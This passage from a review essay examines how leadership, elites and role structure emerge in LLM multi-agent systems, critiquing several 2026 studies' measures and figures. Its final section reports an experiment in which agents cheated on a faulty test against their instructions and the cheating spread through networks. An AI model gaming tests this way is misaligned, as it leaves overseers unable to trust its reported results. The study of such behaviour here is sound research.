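Venkatesh and Cui propose that the concentration comes from preferential attachment among claims. In their model, the exponent β sets how much a claim's past activity counts, as μ does for an agent's ties. Agents whose claims attract work early then stay central. Across conditions, β correlated with the top tenth's share of the work at 0.97.

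But some claims would attract more work no matter who wrote them. The researchers gave each group a tree of subtasks that depended on one another, and a claim about a subtask that twenty others depend on will get more follow-up than one about a side issue. Giving the same early claim to different agents in repeated runs would show whether its author gains a lasting advantage.

### The integration bottleneck

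As groups and cascades grew, agents combined lines of work less often relative to how often they opened new ones. Small groups with short cascades produced 0.21 merges for every event that expanded the work. The largest cascades among 512 agents produced 0.07, or about one merge for every fourteen expansions. If each expansion opened a new branch, each merge would have to combine about fifteen branches to stop the number of branches from growing, but about 86 per cent of all merges combined no more than two claims. Agents can abandon some branches without harm, but this still suggests that a lot of work never reached the final answer.

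Success was highest at moderate levels of coordination, and 68 per cent of the runs with the most intense coordination failed. The failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. Hard problems may explain both the contradictions and the failures, since agents disagree more about them and are less likely to solve them.

An intervention gives better evidence. When a cascade had too few merges for its size, the researchers' code paused expansion and told agents to combine existing branches. Success improved by 2 per cent for question answering in a chain and by 12 per cent for planning in a densely connected group, where the imbalance had been greatest. Effort also became less concentrated. This supports the claim that too little merging harms performance, but it doesn't show that elites cause the harm, because the intervention changed merging and concentration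 together.

The study's figures need checking against the raw data. One table gives 64 power-law exponents, for four tasks, four kinds of event and four layouts. In all sixteen combinations of task and event, the exponent is exactly 0.16 lower for a star than for a chain, and exactly 0.30 lower for a mesh than for a chain. Separate estimates from noisy data would be very unlikely to give identical differences every time.

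### Thousands of role names

Dochkina reports a much flatter kind of organisation from about 25,000 task runs with 8 language models and 4 to 256 agents. She mainly compared four ways of dividing the work. Another language model scored the solutions on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | What an agent knows when it starts | Quality with 8 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The role that one agent has given it | 0.640 |
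| Sequential | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | The roles the others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | The roles agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

In the sequential protocol, the designers fixed the speaking order, but each agent chose its own role or decided not to take part. With 16 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, this protocol again did better than a coordinator, scoring 0.875 against the coordinator's 0.767. Dochkina concludes that a little imposed structure works better than either central control or full autonomy.

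The fixed order replaces much of what a coordinator would do. Agents choose one at a time, so each can see which jobs are taken and fill a gap, and the first agent frames the problem for the rest. In the shared protocol, agents choose simultaneously without seeing any work on the current task, so they often duplicate one another. Dochkina convincingly attributes the difference between the protocols to what agents can see. But the agents with the most freedom also had the least information, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of autonomy.

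In groups of eight, agents invented 5,006 different role names, more than half of which appeared only once. In one set of ten tasks, 16 agents used 115 names. Dochkina takes this to mean that agents reinvent their specialisation for every task, but a "security analyst" and a "risk reviewer" might do the same work. Surprisingly, groups of 64 used almost as many names as groups of eight did, 5,010 in total. Two figures, 75 per cent for 4 agents and 91 per cent for 64, also appear in one place as the share of unique roles and in another as a measure of role stability, which is nearly the opposite.

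In one experiment with the sequential protocol, 38 of the 60 agents that did not contribute had chosen to withdraw, and in groups of 256 about 45 per cent of agents were idle. This may reflect good judgement, or agents late in the queue may simply find the work already done. Shuffling the order between tasks would show whether abstention and roles depend on the agent or on its place in the queue.

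The hierarchy remained shallow. Its depth, measured as the longest chain of agents that depended on one another, rose from 1 with four agents to 2 with 64. In another series it stayed at 1 at every size. Some of the scaling runs over this range used fixed roles, so it is unclear how freely the hierarchy formed. Depth also doesn't measure how central any agent is. The longest chain is the same length whether one agent directs 63 others or the agents form 32 separate pairs, each with a leader and a follower.

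Ji and colleagues found the opposite in their simulated village, where the division of labour became almost completely fixed. Their measure of how fixed this division was levelled off at 0.97 when agents had the same skills and 0.99 when their skills differed. The tasks probably explain much of the contrast, because the villagers produced the same three goods in every round and could keep the same jobs, while Dochkina's agents faced a new problem each time.

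### Five leaders in 707 runs

The strongest evidence that leaders are rare comes from *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave small teams tasks such as speeding up code for graphics chips or proving mathematical statements, mostly for twelve hours at a time. Each agent had its own workspace and could post to a shared forum. In a note, the researchers told each agent how many peers it had and asked it to post clear successes and failures, but they assigned no roles and left posting and reading up to the agents.

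The researchers analysed 166,831 posts from 707 runs with the model Qwen3.8-27B. In 149 runs, agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of those. All five runs involved small teams working on the same task, a search for the source of groundwater contamination. It is also easier for one agent to give most of the instructions in a small team than in a large one.

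In the run that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, five agents had to find nine numbers, including the position and size of the source. Each could submit one guess every two minutes. After about an hour and a half, agent 4 found a promising region. Eight minutes later, agent 2 thanked agent 4 and divided the next round of the search among the team.

Agent 2 continued coordinating for about five hours. When two teammates disagreed about one direction of the search, it announced one test, stated in advance what each result would mean, and closed that direction for everyone after seeing the outcome. Later it set up a relay and assigned each agent a step. In one case, agent 3 opened the post containing its assignment, announced that it was starting, and submitted the assigned guess, all within five minutes of the post.

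These orders had an effect. After two guesses collided, agent 2 told agent 4 to wait, and agent 4 then submitted less than half as often as before. It spent about fifty minutes mostly waiting, and then agent 2 took over agent 4's next step as well.

Agent 2 wrote 31 of the 56 instructions to named teammates. Other agents named it in 302 posts and named agent 4, which had made the discovery, in 248. It would therefore be hard to tell the coordinator from the discoverer by counting mentions, but the difference is clear from the instructions and the submission log.

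The team finished fourth among the ten teams of its size on this task. Its best score rose from 60.3 to 67.9 while agent 2 was coordinating. After agent 2 stopped, the team evidently kept improving without a leader, and its best score reached 73.1. One run isn't enough to tell whether a leader helps.

Most teams coordinated through shared habits. On the groundwater task, 86 per cent of teams adopted the habit of announcing a guess before trying it, and once one agent started, 88 per cent of its teammates followed. Agents also spread their attention fairly evenly, reading the best-scoring agent's posts only 1.26 times as often as they would if they divided their reading equally.

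The task and the prompt made leaders less necessary. Every agent could attempt the whole problem in its own workspace, and the note described the agents as "independently attacking this exact task". A program with parts that must fit together would give agents more reason to accept a coordinator.

Wang and colleagues also tested teams with an assigned manager, and these did worse than teams without one on all three tasks with reported results. But the workers could communicate only with the manager, so adding a manager also meant removing the shared forum. In the fishing experiment, elected leaders could speak with the whole group and were associated with better results.

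### When the set-up supplies the groups or the ranking

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system*, studied the ties among collaborating agents rather than their leaders. They ran nine 150-round simulations, each with 64 DeepSeek-R1 agents. After an interaction, the model could change the strength of a tie by up to three points on a scale from −100 to 100. This produced more than 200,000 updates.

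Agents that shared a contact were more likely to form a new tie with each other than in rewired networks, and ties more often ran in both directions. These results extend the evidence for triadic closure from agents choosing from a list to agents interacting repeatedly. However, each agent's profile included a role and a team, and the researchers fixed some of the starting ties, so the groups were not emergent. Agents from the same community were more likely to connect, which may reflect their assigned roles and teams.

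Larger teams had weaker internal ties, which Chen and colleagues compare to the loss of cohesion in large organisations. The ties could also be weaker simply because an agent that acts once per round has to divide its actions among more teammates. It can direct 50 actions at each of three teammates but only 10 at each of fifteen. The measure of cohesion also ignores whether ties are positive or negative, so a team with strong hostile ties would count as cohesive.

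The researchers also report that two-way ties are more likely when two agents depend on each other equally, but this is partly true by definition. If A directs 30 per cent of its total tie strength at B and B directs 25 per cent at A, the imbalance is 5 points. If B has no tie to A, the imbalance is 30 points. One-way ties will therefore tend to look unbalanced, whatever the reason for them.

A visible ranking can create a similar problem for claims about leaders. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) had 9 to 25 agents draw on a shared canvas for about an hour. Each agent controlled one square of 20 by 20 pixels and could see the whole canvas. The agents were making one picture together but had no target image.

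In the last of four set-ups, each agent also tried to predict how the picture would develop. The system ranked the agents by the accuracy of their predictions, showed them all the ranking, and let them follow the best predictors. Some agents led while others copied them, until a new pattern appeared elsewhere on the canvas and different agents took the lead. Auber suggests that the process reinforces itself, because the picture becomes easier for an agent to predict when many others copy it.

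Auber asks whether the ranking created this hierarchy or only revealed it. In an earlier set-up without scores or rankings, agents imitated some peers more than others, so the ranking can't be the only cause of unequal attention. But agents in that set-up were instructed to copy a neighbour whenever the picture was too complex to describe briefly. If diagonals count, the middle agent on a three-by-three canvas has eight neighbours and a corner agent has three, so position could explain some of the unequal imitation. Auber acknowledges that the sessions did not control for position on the canvas or order in the prompt, and proposes running the agents without visible scores. As with tie counts, showing random values would be a clearer test than hiding the true ones.

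### How the definition decides who leads

*Silo-Bench* (2026) defines an emergent leader more simply, as an agent that receives more than 1.5 times the average number of messages. These leaders did not consistently help. On the hardest tasks, no run with a leader succeeded, compared with 33.3 per cent of runs without one. However, if ten agents received 50 messages at random, at least one agent would pass the threshold in about three runs out of four. An agent may therefore count as a leader under this definition even when no other agent is following it.

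Each of these studies looks for something different.

| Source | What the researchers look for | Would they always find it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh and Cui | The most productive tenth of active agents | Yes | Their share grows with group size |
| *Silo-Bench* | An agent that receives over 1.5 times the average messages | Often, even by chance | No consistent benefit |
| Auber | The best-ranked predictors and their followers | There is always a top rank | Leaders change with the pattern |
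| Dochkina | The longest chain of dependent agents | Yes, but it identifies no leader | Two levels at 64 agents |
| Wang and colleagues | One agent that gives most instructions throughout | No | 5 of 707 runs |

The disagreement between Venkatesh and Cui, who report elites, and Wang and colleagues, who report missing leaders, is smaller than it seems. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the most directive agent typically wrote about a third of the instructions. In a team of ten, that agent is the top tenth, and its share is about 23 percentage points above an equal share. Venkatesh and Cui report an excess of 24 points for claims and call the result an elite, while Wang and colleagues do not count such an agent as a leader because its share is less than a majority.

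Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between the settings. A fixed layout or queue directs the work in a way that a voluntary forum does not, and agents have less reason to keep the same positions when they get new tasks. Applying all the definitions to the same logs would show how much of the disagreement remains.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents with the same task formed teams during the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents, and that one agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active.

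### How ties affect conduct

An agent's ties can change how it behaves as well as what work it does. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

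Vaid chose the ties, so cheaters can't have sought one another out. This makes influence a much better explanation than homophily. Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in random networks and 26 per cent in clustered ones, which fits the idea that tight groups contain the spread, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. It also did not test whether a cheating hub would do more damage than a less connected cheater. The glass-ceiling experiments found that false claims did more damage when they started with a central agent.

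The effect depended on the problem and probably on the model. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the network agents ran on one OpenAI model. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the test, 12 per cent of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when the honest agents stayed silent.
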